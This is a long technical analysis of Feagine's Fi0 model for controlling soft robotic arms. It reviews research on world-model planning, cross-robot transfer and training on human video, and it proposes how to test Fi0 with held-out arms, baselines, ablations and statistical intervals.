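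Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, carried out the candidate plans in simulation to measure how often this kind of choice goes wrong. In a maze task with a small search, the final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3 percent of episodes. The plan with the best score succeeded in 56.2 percent, and a random one in 34.0 percent. The score was less reliable for the final candidates than for those at the start of the search. Zhang and Li attribute this to repeated selection, which they say left plans that differed mainly in ways the score did not measure well.

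They also tested perfect predictions by scoring each plan on its actual outcome. This removed most of the ranking error in the maze but little in a block-pushing task, so in some tasks even a perfect WDM would not make up for a poor MAWA. Replanning was more dependable. Combined with a larger search, it raised success in the maze from 77.1 to 91.0 percent, because the planner could correct a bad choice after seeing its first effects. Replanning can't undo a spill, however, so the risk score has to be right before the robot acts.

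In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the model from *Cosmos Policy* in simulated household tasks. They returned to 48 decision points and tried 16 candidates at each. Random choice succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, and perfect choice would have succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. The choice affected the outcome at only six of the 48 points, because at the others the candidates either all succeeded or all failed.

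The tested scores recovered little of the possible gain. In complete runs with four candidates per decision, the success rate was 66.8 percent with the best score and 65.9 percent without any choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These runs used the model without the extra training on failures behind the 12.5 percent gain on real robots, which may partly explain why their gain was smaller. MAWA could still be worthwhile if it prevents a few serious mistakes, even if that might barely change the average success rate.

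The uncertainty score can also be too low when the model controls a new arm. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the actions to which it gives an 80 percent chance of success do succeed. Engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, but models trained on the same arms may all make the same wrong prediction for a new one. In the scoring example with w = 0.25, raising the direct path's uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers its score to 1.075, and the detour wins. An overconfident model that left the uncertainty at 0.1 would choose the direct path and send the arm past the cup.

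### Contact

A small error in free space usually has little effect, but near an object it can change the outcome. If an arm is meant to pass 1 cm from the cup, an error of 9 mm is harmless, but an error of 11 mm may knock the cup over. The bending errors measured on Peng's flying arm could move its tip by about 2 cm. With similar errors, the WDM could not predict whether the arm would hit the cup, and MAWA should give the path a high risk or a high uncertainty.

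Meta's results fit this pattern. The planner reached every target position when the arm only had to move its gripper there, but it grasped the box in just a quarter of the trials. Video doesn't record force, so a WDM trained mostly on video would have a weak basis for predicting whether the arm will push an obstacle aside or trap someone's hand against it.

### Acting without comparing futures

A direct policy avoids these problems by going from observation to action in one pass. It is faster and has fewer parts that can fail, but it does not explicitly predict what its actions will do.

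World-action models lie between the two approaches. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present NVIDIA's DreamZero, which generates a short video of the future together with the actions that would produce it. It doesn't generate several futures and choose among them. The researchers tested it on a two-armed AgiBot G1 in new places with new objects, with 80 attempts at each set of ten tasks. The figures are average progress through the task:

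| Tasks | DreamZero | Best direct policy |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Not in the training data | 39.5% | 16.3% |

At first, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement. The researchers cut this to 150 milliseconds, but the fastest version scored 74 percent on clearing a table, compared with 83 percent for a slower one. DreamZero still runs only about seven times a second on two data-centre chips, whereas direct policies can run over 20 times a second on consumer hardware. A small mobile robot with an A01 could not carry such chips, so it would need a much smaller model or a fast connection to a server.

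Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in its predicted videos, which the robot followed closely. In principle, MAWA could catch such an error by rejecting the bad future and choosing another, but not if the WDM made the same mistake about every candidate.

DreamZero beat direct policies by 35 points on familiar tasks, while choosing among candidates added about 1 to 12 points in the tests by Yuan and colleagues and by Alrasheed and colleagues. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that learning to predict helps more than choosing among predictions. Fi0 would get this larger benefit only if the part that generates actions shares what the WDM has learned. Feagine doesn't say whether it does.

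### Predictions for an unfamiliar body

Ye and colleagues also moved DreamZero to another robot, the YAM. After further training on 30 minutes of recordings, DreamZero could follow instructions about objects that were not in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The researchers think it helped that both robots have two arms with simple grippers. They expect robots with more degrees of freedom to need more data, and robots that resemble people to benefit more from human video. By that reasoning, Feagine's arms would need less data because they have few degrees of freedom, but would benefit less from human video because they look nothing like a person.

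Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *XEWorld*, with no training on the new robots. They built identical simulated scenes for five two-armed robots, trained four world models on three of them, and tested the models on the other two, the Franka and the Piper. All four models generated worse images of both new robots. On the Franka, the image error was 38 to 221 percent higher than on the robots used in training. Errors in the predicted motion of objects also rose on the Franka but fell slightly on the Piper. The object-motion results are somewhat better news for Fi0, because planning depends more on where the cube will go than on what the arm will look like.

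Giving the models a reference picture of the new robot lowered the image error around the robot by only 7 or 8 percent, and eight more views added almost nothing. A rendering of the robot in its correct pose at every moment lowered the error by 45 to 50 percent. The models also did much better when the researchers showed the intended movement in the image than when they supplied joint angles as numbers. Fine-tuning on 25 recordings of the Franka reduced the image error on that robot by 30 percent but raised the error on one of the familiar robots by 69 percent.

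These descriptions were pictures and clips, so the results don't directly test an Embodiment Graph. But they suggest that a list of lengths and segments won't be enough, and that the WDM needs the arm's pose at each future step. Motor commands alone don't determine a soft arm's pose, so the WDM has to predict the pose too.

Three-dimensional representations may transfer better than images. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) describes a model that represents the scene as points in space and predicts how they move. On three robot hands it was not trained on, its errors were broadly similar to those for predictions within a single body. *SkelWAM* (2026) uses a skeleton as a common description of how different robots look and should move. Engineers could similarly describe a soft arm by points along its centreline. However, these tests used jointed hands and arms, so they don't show whether the predictions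 would hold for an arm that sags under a load or bends against the edge of a box.

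## Training data from people, other robots and simulation

Every part of Fi0 has to learn from examples, whether it interprets a demonstration, proposes an action or predicts a result. There are probably few recordings of soft arms, so most examples have to come from people, rigid robots or simulation.

### The sources Feagine has named

In June 2026, 钛媒体 described three streams of data:

- recordings from industry robots in a range of settings
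- human movements, which Feagine collects by teaching and by teleoperation (a person steering a robot from a distance)
- recordings that come back from Feagine's own arms in use

Other reports from that month also list first-person human video and recordings from rigid arms (Franka, UR and xArm), humanoids and mobile robots. All of this concerns the company's wider data system and doesn't establish what Fi0 was trained on. Darth Sahara noted that Feagine hasn't disclosed the size or composition of the training set.

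Recordings from Feagine's own arms match the hardware best, but nobody will run the arms for long until they are useful. Teleoperation is slow and hard to do outside the laboratory. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, attribute this to hardware and safety limits for humanoids, whereas a person with a camera can record almost anywhere. A 750 g arm should be easier to bring into a kitchen than a humanoid, but someone still has to control it.

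Data from rigid arms is useful mainly as a starting point. Junge and Hughes tried two existing models on a soft arm, and both initially failed. After fine-tuning, the soft arm performed as well as the rigid one.

To record human video, Feagine makes a 300 g headband with a motion sensor and six cameras that each take 30 images a second. It stores three hours of recording. A hundred people wearing one for six hours a day would record 20,000 hours in about seven working weeks, so a small company could collect data on a large scale.

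The accuracy of the data is harder to judge. Feagine reports calibration errors below 0.7 pixels, but these apply to the cameras, not to the measured position of the hand. It also reports that the hand skeleton drawn over the video agrees almost perfectly with the 3D data. But its software draws the skeleton from that same 3D data, so the two would agree even if the data were wrong.

### From a hand's path to an arm's bends

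Feagine's data pipeline has six steps, and the last is "Retarget", which converts a human recording into training data for different robots. The company has not published its method. For a soft arm, retargeting would typically work like this:

1. Software recovers the position and direction of the hand at each moment and expresses them relative to the robot's base.
2. For each point on the path, it searches for the bends q that best match the hand, by minimizing ‖p(q) − p\*‖² + α(angle error)² + β‖q − q_previous‖². Here p(q) is the position of the arm's tip, p\* is the position of the hand, and α and β are weights. The last term discourages sudden changes of shape.
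3. It discards points that the arm can't reach, and the whole recording if an essential part is missing.
4. It stores the bends, or the matching cable lengths, with the images and a description of the body.
5. It changes the length or the number of segments and starts again.

Suppose the hand points forward and is 19 cm to the side and 19 cm forward, where the tip of the S-shaped A02 ended up earlier. The A02 can match both the hand's position and its direction. A single 30 cm segment can match only the position, which may be good enough for nudging a ball but useless for inserting a plug. The 12 cm A01 is too short to reach the hand's position, so the software discards the point.

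The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a similar conversion in EgoVLA, a model that learns from first-person video. It predicts how a human wrist and hand will move, and software then calculates the corresponding robot actions. But the paper *EgoVLA* (2025) reports that the model can't control a robot until it has also trained on a moderate amount of robot data.

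Feagine's data page lists the path of the end effector among the things the company transfers between bodies, but Feagine writes in its launch release that a human path "rarely converts into control commands" for other bodies. These statements can both be true if Feagine uses retargeting for training and skill tokens when the robot is in use. Still, if paths rarely convert, step 3 may discard much of the data.

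### One recording, twenty bodies

If Feagine retargets 1,000 recordings to 20 bodies and every conversion succeeds, it has 20,000 training samples but still only 1,000 task situations. A recording of a cube in a kitchen, for example, would become 20 samples with the same cube and the same kitchen.

These copies could help a model learn how actions should change with the body. Software can vary length and segment count separately, but the two don't vary separately across Feagine's three products. The copies don't add to the variety of objects and rooms, which seems to matter a great deal. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared training on human video from one source with training on a similar amount from several. The error in predicting a robot's wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high with one source, although a difference in the robot data may explain part of the gap.

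Retargeting also can't restore what the recording lacks, such as contact force. Even how open a hand is while it handles something is hard to estimate from video, so Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, took wrist movements from human video but left the gripper out. Their model learned to use its gripper from robot data alone. The images are also a problem because they still show a human hand after the software has replaced the actions.

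Retargeting mostly teaches a soft arm to imitate a human one, so the largest loss for Feagine may be the movements that only a soft arm can make. Peng's flying arm picked up a drill by winding around it, which people don't do with their arms, and a path for the tip doesn't specify which parts of the arm should press against the object. Training data for wrapping has to come from teleoperating a real soft arm or from simulation.

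### Simulated soft arms

Shunwei Capital, one of Feagine's investors, argues in the article by 钛媒体 that the company can turn a little real data into a large amount of useful simulated data. Engineers would start with a physical model of the arm whose parameters φ describe properties such as stiffness, friction and cable stretch. They then move the real arm, record its shape x at each step k, and choose the φ that minimizes

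Σₖ ‖x_real(k) − x_sim(k; φ)‖²

Engineers need to record the segment both bending and straightening to tell cable stretch from friction. Stretch reduces the bend in both directions, whereas friction reduces it during bending and increases it during straightening. In an invented example, the motor takes in enough cable for a 90° bend, but the real segment bends only 80°. When the segment passes the same motor position while straightening, its bend is 94°. Stretch therefore accounts for 3° and friction for 7°. If the engineers recorded only the bending movement, they wouldn't know the cause, and the simulated arm would straighten incorrectly.

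With a calibrated model, a computer can generate attempts with many objects, arm lengths and starting positions. It can label each attempt with the exact contact forces and include failures that would damage real equipment. Engineers often also vary friction and stiffness between attempts so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value of either.

Simulation and reality will probably still differ most in contact, where soft arms are most useful. A rope wound once around a post can hold e^(2πμ) times the pull on its free end, where μ is the coefficient of friction. That is 6.6 times if μ is 0.3, but 3.5 times if it is 0.2. A soft arm is stiffer than a rope, so the formula is a rough guide, but a modest error in friction could decide whether a simulated grip would hold in reality. Simulated reaching and bending should transfer more easily. OmniAct's training in simulation transferred to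 real rigid arms, but nobody has published a comparable test for soft ones.

### Does human video make robots better?

There is now strong evidence that data from people can help train robots, at least for robots with jointed arms. Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks. Each task included something absent from the robot data, such as a new kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs. They fine-tuned one model on robot data alone and another on an equal mix of robot and human data.

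| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Models with little or no earlier training on varied robot data got no benefit from the human video, and the benefit was greatest when that training also included other kinds of robot. A company that hopes to replace robot data with headband recordings may therefore first need a large robot dataset or someone else's trained model.

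Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with recordings from robots. For the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as useful as data from the target robot. For clearing the table, the score in that comparison was 65 percent with data from the target robot and 25 percent with human video. Using 400 demonstrations from a different arm, the UR5, gave a result similar to that for human video, better than no extra data but worse than data from the target robot. Recordings from people and from rigid arms may therefore be about equally useful to Feagine, and neither would replace recordings from soft arms.

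Cameras on people's wrists improved the results for the dresser and the table, but not for the other two tasks. Feagine's headband has no wrist cameras, so it may miss some close-up detail.

Larger experiments have tested whether a model can be trained on human video first and robot data later. *Motus2* (2026) reports results on five tasks that require dexterous hands, with 20 attempts at each. A model trained without human video failed every attempt, even after fine-tuning on the target robot. Adding human video raised the average success rate to 51 percent, and adding further robot training before the fine-tuning raised it to 84 percent.

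### What more hours add

*EgoScale* (2026) describes training on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. Error in predicting human movements fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the hours, and performance on real robots also improved. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step.

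*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) covers the widest range and gives these success rates:

| Hours of human video | New scenes | Randomized conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In familiar conditions, success stayed between 87.4 and 89.0 percent as the amount of human video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours. Human video seems to help a robot cope with unfamiliar places much more than it improves work the robot already does well.

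The gains in *EgoStudy* were smaller. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1 to 100 percent of a roughly 1,850-hour collection. The success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for a model that outputs actions directly, and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for one that also predicts video. These differences of 13 and 14 attempts out of 240 could be due to chance, but the models' errors on held-out robot recordings also fell.

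Predictions of where the wrist would go improved by about 10 to 20 percent, but predictions of how it would turn and where the fingertips would be did not improve consistently. The researchers suspect that errors in tracking hands from video hide small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep contact.

Feagine's arms have no human-like fingers, so they don't need detailed finger data, and the wrist's path is the easiest part of a recording to retarget. But the direction of the gripper matters more, because it largely determines which shape the arm has to take. If human video teaches direction poorly, Fi0 needs another source for it. What a model learns from such data is still an open question. XPENG Robotics' *Inside Fe0* describes the benefit of mixing robot and human data as widely accepted but poorly understood.

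### The data flywheel

钛媒体 describes Feagine's plan as a loop in which data improves the model, a better model succeeds more often, customers can use the arms in more places, and those arms send back more data. The outlet objects that more data brings diminishing returns, that the loop works only while the data stays varied and good, and that Feagine is still at an early stage.

In *Open-HumanWAM*, the returns from more data diminished steeply. In new scenes, the first 100 hours added 19.9 percentage points and the last 45,000 added 10.8. From 100 to 50,000 hours, each tenfold increase in data added about 9 points, so each doubling added about 2.7. If data from deployed arms followed the same pattern, a 2.7-point improvement would have to attract enough new use to double the data again, or progress would slow. An improvement of that size might do so once, when the arms become reliable enough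 for a large new market, but it is unlikely to do so every time.

However, the returns from additional data may increase at first. In experiments by Kareer and colleagues, human video became useful only after the model had trained on enough varied robot data. Feagine could be at a similar stage, where each new kind of data makes the others more valuable. If so, it would have to pay for a lot of data before the loop helped.

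Collecting varied data may be harder than collecting enough hours. A hundred arms recording for four hours a day would produce 146,000 hours in a year. But an arm that makes the same pick all day provides few new situations, and customers tend to use robots in conditions the robots already handle. Most of the data would therefore come from familiar conditions, where extra human video hardly helped. Recordings of failures and of attempts in new places would be the most useful. Customers would also have to agree to share their recordings, and a laboratory that runs its own software on an A02 would provide no examples of Fi0's decisions.

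Competitors are working on a much larger scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes using more than 10,000 hours of data from different robots just to adapt a model from handheld grippers to robot bodies, a smaller change than from a human hand to a soft arm. At a forum in July 2026, Yao Maoqing (姚卯青) of AgiBot estimated that robots that can do everyday tasks on request, without special preparation, might require around 100 million hours of data, according to 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青*. Wanxun (万勋科技), another Chinese maker of soft robots, already advertises 10 million real operations, according to the headline of 雷峰网's *从Demo到1000万次真实作业，万勋发布NOVA2.0柔性具身大脑*. Feagine has not published how many hours of data its arms have sent back, or whether training on that data has improved any version of its model.

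## What has been measured, and what a test of Fi0 would need

Feagine has not published a success rate for Fi0 on any task or arm. The public evidence consists of the company's descriptions, one older figure about its arms, and results for other companies' models.

### What is public about Fi0

On 16 August, Darth Sahara noted that, apart from the training data, Feagine had not disclosed Fi0's number of parameters, implementation details or evaluation method. The company had also given no success rates for the same tasks on the A01, A02 and A03, no comparison with a separate control model for each arm, and no information on delays, recovery from errors or safety.

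The success rates on the three arms would show whether a skill survives a change of body. Comparing the shared model with separate models would show whether sharing is worthwhile, because someone who owns only an A02 has no reason to prefer a shared model that does worse than one trained for the A02 alone. The number of parameters matters because a large model may not run on a small mobile robot's computer.

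Other press coverage mostly introduced the idea. *Chińczycy połączyli człowieka z ośmiornicą* (Kowal, 2026), for example, presented it to Polish readers as intelligence not tied to one robot shape. Feagine appears to have published no results since then. This counts slightly against the model, because companies with good results usually publish them. But a company less than two years old may not have finished its tests, or may want to keep the results from competitors.

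Feagine's two English texts also differ in how confident they are:

| Subject | Press release | Technical article |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a task after a change of body | Fi0 keeps it | Feagine aims to study how a model can keep it |
| Different camera positions | Fi0 handles them | Fi0 aims to depend less on them |
| Robots other than the soft arms | Fi0's reach extends to them | Coping with soft arms should help with them |

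In the technical article, Feagine writes, "We hope to study whether the model can learn continuous structure about embodiment", which is how researchers describe an experiment they have not finished. Feagine is also tentative in the release, where it writes that Fi0 "asks whether" a robot's acquired intelligence survives a change of body. The technical article is confident that Fi0 can take demonstrations as input, but a model can accept a recording and still fail at the task. The article is still the more cautious of the two texts and probably the better guide, and in it Feagine describes transfer as a research goal.

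### The 95 percent figure

The only success rate reported for Feagine predates the announcement of Fi0. On 30 June, 钛媒体 reported that the rate "in operation" was above 95 percent. The figure comes at the end of a passage on Feagine's calibrated simulation, so it most likely describes how well an arm works after engineers calibrate it. The passage does not mention a change of body, a human demonstration or an unfamiliar task.

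Even as a measure of control, the figure means little without knowing the tasks and the number of attempts. Touching a 10 cm target in open space 95 percent of the time would be unremarkable, but inserting a plug that often would be excellent for a soft arm. If the rate comes from 19 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 99 percent. With 950 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be 93 to 96 percent.

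### Transfer with and without new data

Other companies and research groups have measured transfer between robots, but they use "transfer" to mean several different things. Sometimes the model has no data from the new robot. Sometimes it has trained on that robot, but not on the task. In other cases, it fine-tunes on recordings of the new robot doing the task, which the customer has to collect.

In one of the most impressive results without new data for the task, Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on the robot without laundry data about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at steering the robot. The comparison gives an idea of how hard the change of body is, because even a skilled operator has to find out how a particular robot grips cloth. But it is lenient, since the operators would presumably improve with practice. The company also claims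 only that the robot was new to laundry, not that the model had never trained on the robot.

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and accepts an unusually detailed prompt. Besides the instruction, the prompt can include labels for the speed and quality of a recording and "subgoal images", which show how the scene should look a little later. The quality labels run from 1 to 5 and let the company train on poor attempts, because the user can ask for the best quality when the robot is at work. A separate model generates the subgoal images from the instruction and the current scene.

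A subgoal image does some of what Feagine wants from its skill tokens, since it specifies a result and leaves the robot to find the movement. But the image can also show where the gripper should be, so it doesn't fully separate the result from the movement. Physical Intelligence builds the prompt from text, labels and images, without a graph of the robot's body. Varied data and a good prompt may therefore be enough for a fair amount of transfer between jointed arms, and Feagine would have to show that its Embodiment Graph adds something.

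After fine-tuning, models can control a much wider range of bodies. In its October announcement, Physical Intelligence describes a wheel loader that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab, and a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of spacers after its makers had worked with the service for four days. Customers record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. The company chose these examples to advertise the service, so they show that a model can adapt to a very different machine, but not how often this works or how much data it takes.

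These results and some from earlier sections fit together as follows:

| Result | New data from the robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folding a T-shirt | None for laundry | Similar to expert operators' first attempts |
| OmniAct moving an object with two unfamiliar arms | None | 14 and 13 successes in 20 attempts |
| DreamZero on the two-armed YAM | 30 minutes of recordings | Followed instructions about objects not in the recordings |
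| Two existing models on a soft arm | Recordings for fine-tuning | Failed before fine-tuning, matched a rigid arm afterwards |

OmniAct is the best evidence that a model can control an arm it has never trained on, although moving an object is much easier than folding a shirt. None of these results combines a dexterous task, an entirely new body and no new data. The release suggests that Fi0 can carry skills to new bodies without separate training for each, so Feagine promises something near the limit of what others have achieved with jointed robots.

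Other improvements are easy to confuse with transfer. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes tests on real robots in unseen environments, but working in a new environment is a different challenge from working with a new body. Google DeepMind's recent models have also improved in other ways. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) emphasizes whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) emphasizes dexterity, reliability and safety. A robot can improve in all of these ways without its skills becoming easier to move to another body.

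### Learned control on soft arms

The last row of the table, from Junge and Hughes, is the most relevant to Fi0. The results were encouraging for fine-tuning, but transfer failed without new data. Models of this kind usually receive no structured description of the robot, so that failure doesn't rule out that an Embodiment Graph would help.

The Chinese company Wanxun has a product closer to Feagine's. In September it announced NOVA2.0, a second version of the control system for its soft robots, which run on compressed air. According to 雷峰网, it can control a single joint, one soft arm, two arms, or a soft hand or humanoid. An upper layer plans the task, and a lower layer adapts movements from a library of existing skills. The company says that the lower layer generates a path in 20 milliseconds and that a new task needs as little as 1 percent of the usual starting data.

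If the 20 milliseconds include everything from sensing to command, that is fast enough to be useful, because the tip of an A03 at top speed would move only 2.3 cm in that time. Adapting stored movements is also a sensible way to save data, though it probably works best when a new task resembles an old one.

Wanxun advertises ten million operations across more than 40 kinds of work, and says the demands on its robots have included a success rate above 99.9 percent. It does not name the tasks behind that figure or define success, so a job might count as successful even if the robot finished it on the third try. At 99.9 percent, three million operations could still include up to 3,000 failures, which might be acceptable when cleaning a window but not when working next to a power line.

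If the figures are right, they are good evidence that soft robots can do repetitive commercial work reliably. They are much weaker evidence that skills can move between bodies. To show that, Wanxun would have to publish success rates for the same task on different robots, along with how much each robot had trained on it. It has not published such figures, so its claim that one system suits many bodies has much the same weakness as Feagine's.

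### What competitors disclose

Xiaomi is a useful comparison because it released its model's code in the same month as Feagine's launch. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that the release covers further training on real robots, deployment and benchmark evaluation.

| | Fi0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | NOVA2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Amount not disclosed | Over 100,000 hours from handheld grippers and 10,000 from various robots | Data from commercial work, hours not given |
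| Code | No release announced | Released | No release announced |
| Success rate | None | 57.6% on RoboCasa365, a simulated household benchmark | Above 99.9% in some commercial work |
| Comparison | None | Previous best was 46.6% | No named competitor |

The 57.6 percent is the most useful success rate in the table because other researchers can run the same benchmark and compare their results with the previous best model's. Wanxun's rate is much higher, but they can't check it because the tasks are unspecified.

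Feagine is much smaller than Xiaomi and may not want to give its code away. But it could publish a good test without releasing the model, for example by letting an outside laboratory evaluate the model on Feagine's computers. It already supplies simulation environments with the A02 and A03, so it could also publish simulated tasks for other groups to try with their own models.

### Which arm to hold back

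A fair test of transfer would train Fi0 on two of the arms and test it on the third, then repeat this until each arm had been the unfamiliar one. The three results would mean different things:

| Arm held back | Training arms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A02 | A01 and A03 | Finding behavior between two known cases |
| A03 | A01 and A02 | Using a third segment and a longer reach |
| A01 | A02 and A03 | Avoiding movements that one segment cannot make |

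Fi0 would probably do best on the A02, since the A02 is between the other two in length and number of segments. Feagine should therefore publish all three results separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on the A03.

If an arm is held back from training, its simulated version and any human recordings that software has converted for it have to be held back too. A few minutes of free movement to measure the arm's stiffness and friction seem reasonable, because any new soft arm needs calibration, but every competing method should get the same measurements.

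Feagine hopes that Fi0 can learn continuous structure rather than just switch between known robots. This needs a further test, which the company could run on made-to-order, single-segment arms 30, 40 and 50 cm long. Fi0 would train on the 30 and 50 cm arms, then have to move the tip of the 40 cm arm 10 cm to the side. In the constant-curvature model, this movement takes a bend of about 40° on the 30 cm arm, 29° on the 40 cm arm and 23° on the 50 cm arm.

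If Fi0 bends the new arm as it would the 30 cm one, by 40°, the tip will move 13.3 cm. If it bends the new arm as it would the 50 cm one, the tip will move only 8 cm. If it has learned how the bend depends on length, the tip should move close to 10 cm. The researchers would have to measure the first movement, before the model can use camera images to correct any error.

### Choosing tasks for unequal arms

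The arms have to be tested on the same tasks, but they can't all do the same things. An A01 on a fixed base can push a light object or press a button within a few centimetres. The cube and the bowl suit an A02 or A03 with a gripper, and reaching around an obstacle is the task that most needs the A03. A good test would include a few simple tasks for all three arms and some harder ones for the two larger arms. Objects in the simple tasks would have to weigh less than 200 g, or even less if the A01 has to carry a gripper.

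Before the test, a person should steer each arm through the task with every arrangement of the objects. If an experienced operator can't put the cube in the bowl with an A02, Fi0's failure with that arm is weak evidence about its ability to transfer skills. The operator's success rate is also a baseline for judging Fi0's, as it was for π0.7. Succeeding in 28 of 50 attempts is poor if the operator managed 49, but good if the operator managed 30.

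Since Fi0 is supposed to cope with new bodies and also with new tasks, the test should separate the two:

| | Familiar arm | Unfamiliar arm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | Ordinary skill | Transfer to a new body |
| New task, one human demonstration | Learning from a demonstration | Both at once |

The other results are hard to interpret without the upper left one. If a model succeeds 40 percent of the time on a new arm, its success rate has halved if it was 80 percent on the old arms, but hasn't changed if it was 40 percent. Success in the lower right would be the strongest support for Feagine's case. The new tasks should have goals that aren't obvious from the scene, such as placing three objects in an unusual order.

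### What to compare it with

Three simpler methods would make good comparisons for Fi0. Each should have the same cameras and training recordings as Fi0, and a similar amount of computing time. Feagine's engineers would also have to spend about as much effort tuning them as tuning Fi0, because poorly tuned alternatives could make Fi0 look better than it is.

A test could compare Fi0 with a separate policy for each arm. On a familiar arm, this would show whether Fi0's generality makes it perform worse. On the unfamiliar arm, the separate policy needs demonstrations to learn from, so the researchers could train it on 10, 25, 50 and 100 and find the number at which it matches Fi0. If it needs 50, Fi0 has saved the customer 50 demonstrations, or four to five hours per task at the pace of the HOST experiment. This number would be more useful to a customer than a success rate alone, since a small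 saving may not justify a complicated model.

A robot-ID model would use the same network as Fi0, but with a label for each robot in place of the Embodiment Graph. It would have no label for a new arm, so the researchers could give it the label of the most similar arm it knows. They could then train both models on the same small set of recordings from the new arm and compare how quickly each improves. If the ID model caught up after ten recordings, the graph would be useful mainly before that point.

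The other comparison would be with a model that outputs a path for the gripper and relies on a conventional controller for each arm to follow it. This is close to Feagine's June design and may be hard to beat. Fi0 should have an advantage where the shape of the whole arm matters, as when an A03 reaches around a cup. If Fi0 did no better even there, the June design would have been sufficient.

### Removing one part at a time

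If Fi0 won these comparisons, the reason could still be more or better training data. To find out which parts of the model help, the researchers would replace them one at a time:

| Part | Replacement | Where a difference should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Encoder | A written instruction | Tasks with a goal that isn't obvious |
| Cross-view World Encoder | An ordinary image encoder | Demonstrations filmed from new positions |
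| Embodiment Graph | A robot ID | The arm held back from training |
| WDM and MAWA | Carrying out the first candidate action | Movements close to obstacles |
| MAWA's four scores | A score for progress only | Spills and collisions |

A test has to remove the WDM and MAWA together, because MAWA has nothing to score without predictions. Each reduced version also has to be trained separately. Switching off an input in a finished model usually hurts its performance, but only because the model has learned to rely on that input. A version trained without it may get the same information elsewhere, as OmniAct apparently did without its graph.

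The researchers could also easily check whether Fi0 uses the graph at all by giving it the graph of an A02 while it controls a simulated A03. If its actions hardly change, it is not using the graph and is probably recognizing the arm from the images. This test is best done in simulation, since a model that relies on the graph might swing a real A03 into the table.

To test WDM and MAWA, the researchers should record how long each decision takes, how hard the arm hits things, and how often it recovers from a slip, as well as success rates. They could also check whether MAWA's estimates are well calibrated, especially on the unfamiliar arm.

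### A robot from another maker

A01, A02 and A03 come from the same maker, move in the same way, and probably use similar motors and cables. A model could transfer well among them and fail on everything else. Feagine claims that Fi0 can work with more than the company's own arms, so the test should include at least one robot from another company. A common jointed arm such as the Franka would allow comparisons with other models. An air-driven soft arm would be a better test of the graph, because it is soft like Feagine's arms but has no cables.

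People outside Feagine should fill in the graph for this robot using only the company's instructions, and record how long it takes and which entries they have trouble with. If a Feagine engineer has to spend a week adjusting the graph, the model still transfers in some sense, but the customer is paying for a week of engineering instead of a week of data collection.

### How many attempts are enough

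Suppose Fi0 puts the cube in the bowl in 40 of 50 attempts. The observed rate is 80 percent, but another 50 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

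where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For p = 0.8, it gives:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

Many of the experiments on real robots in earlier sections used only 10 or 20 attempts per task, which is enough to detect a large difference in success rate but not a modest one. With ten attempts, a robot that fails half the time is barely distinguishable from one that almost never fails.

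Comparisons need even more attempts, because both rates are uncertain. If Fi0's true rate is 80 percent and a competitor's is 70 percent, the researchers need about 290 attempts with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the competitor's true rate is 60 percent, about 80 attempts with each are enough.

Using the same arrangements of objects for both methods can reduce these numbers. Suppose Fi0 succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts and a competitor in 33 of 50. If the two sets of attempts are unrelated, a gap this large could easily be luck. But if both methods face the same 50 arrangements, researchers can count the arrangements where only one method succeeded. If Fi0 alone succeeded in eight and the competitor alone in one, the totals would be fairly good evidence for Fi0, because two equally good methods would produce such an uneven split only about 4 percent of the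 time.

A table of results by NVIDIA shows how much the choice of tasks matters even with hundreds of attempts. It lists the successes of many models in three sets of trials:

| Attempts | π0.5 | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 142 | 140 |
| 840 | 200 | 147 |
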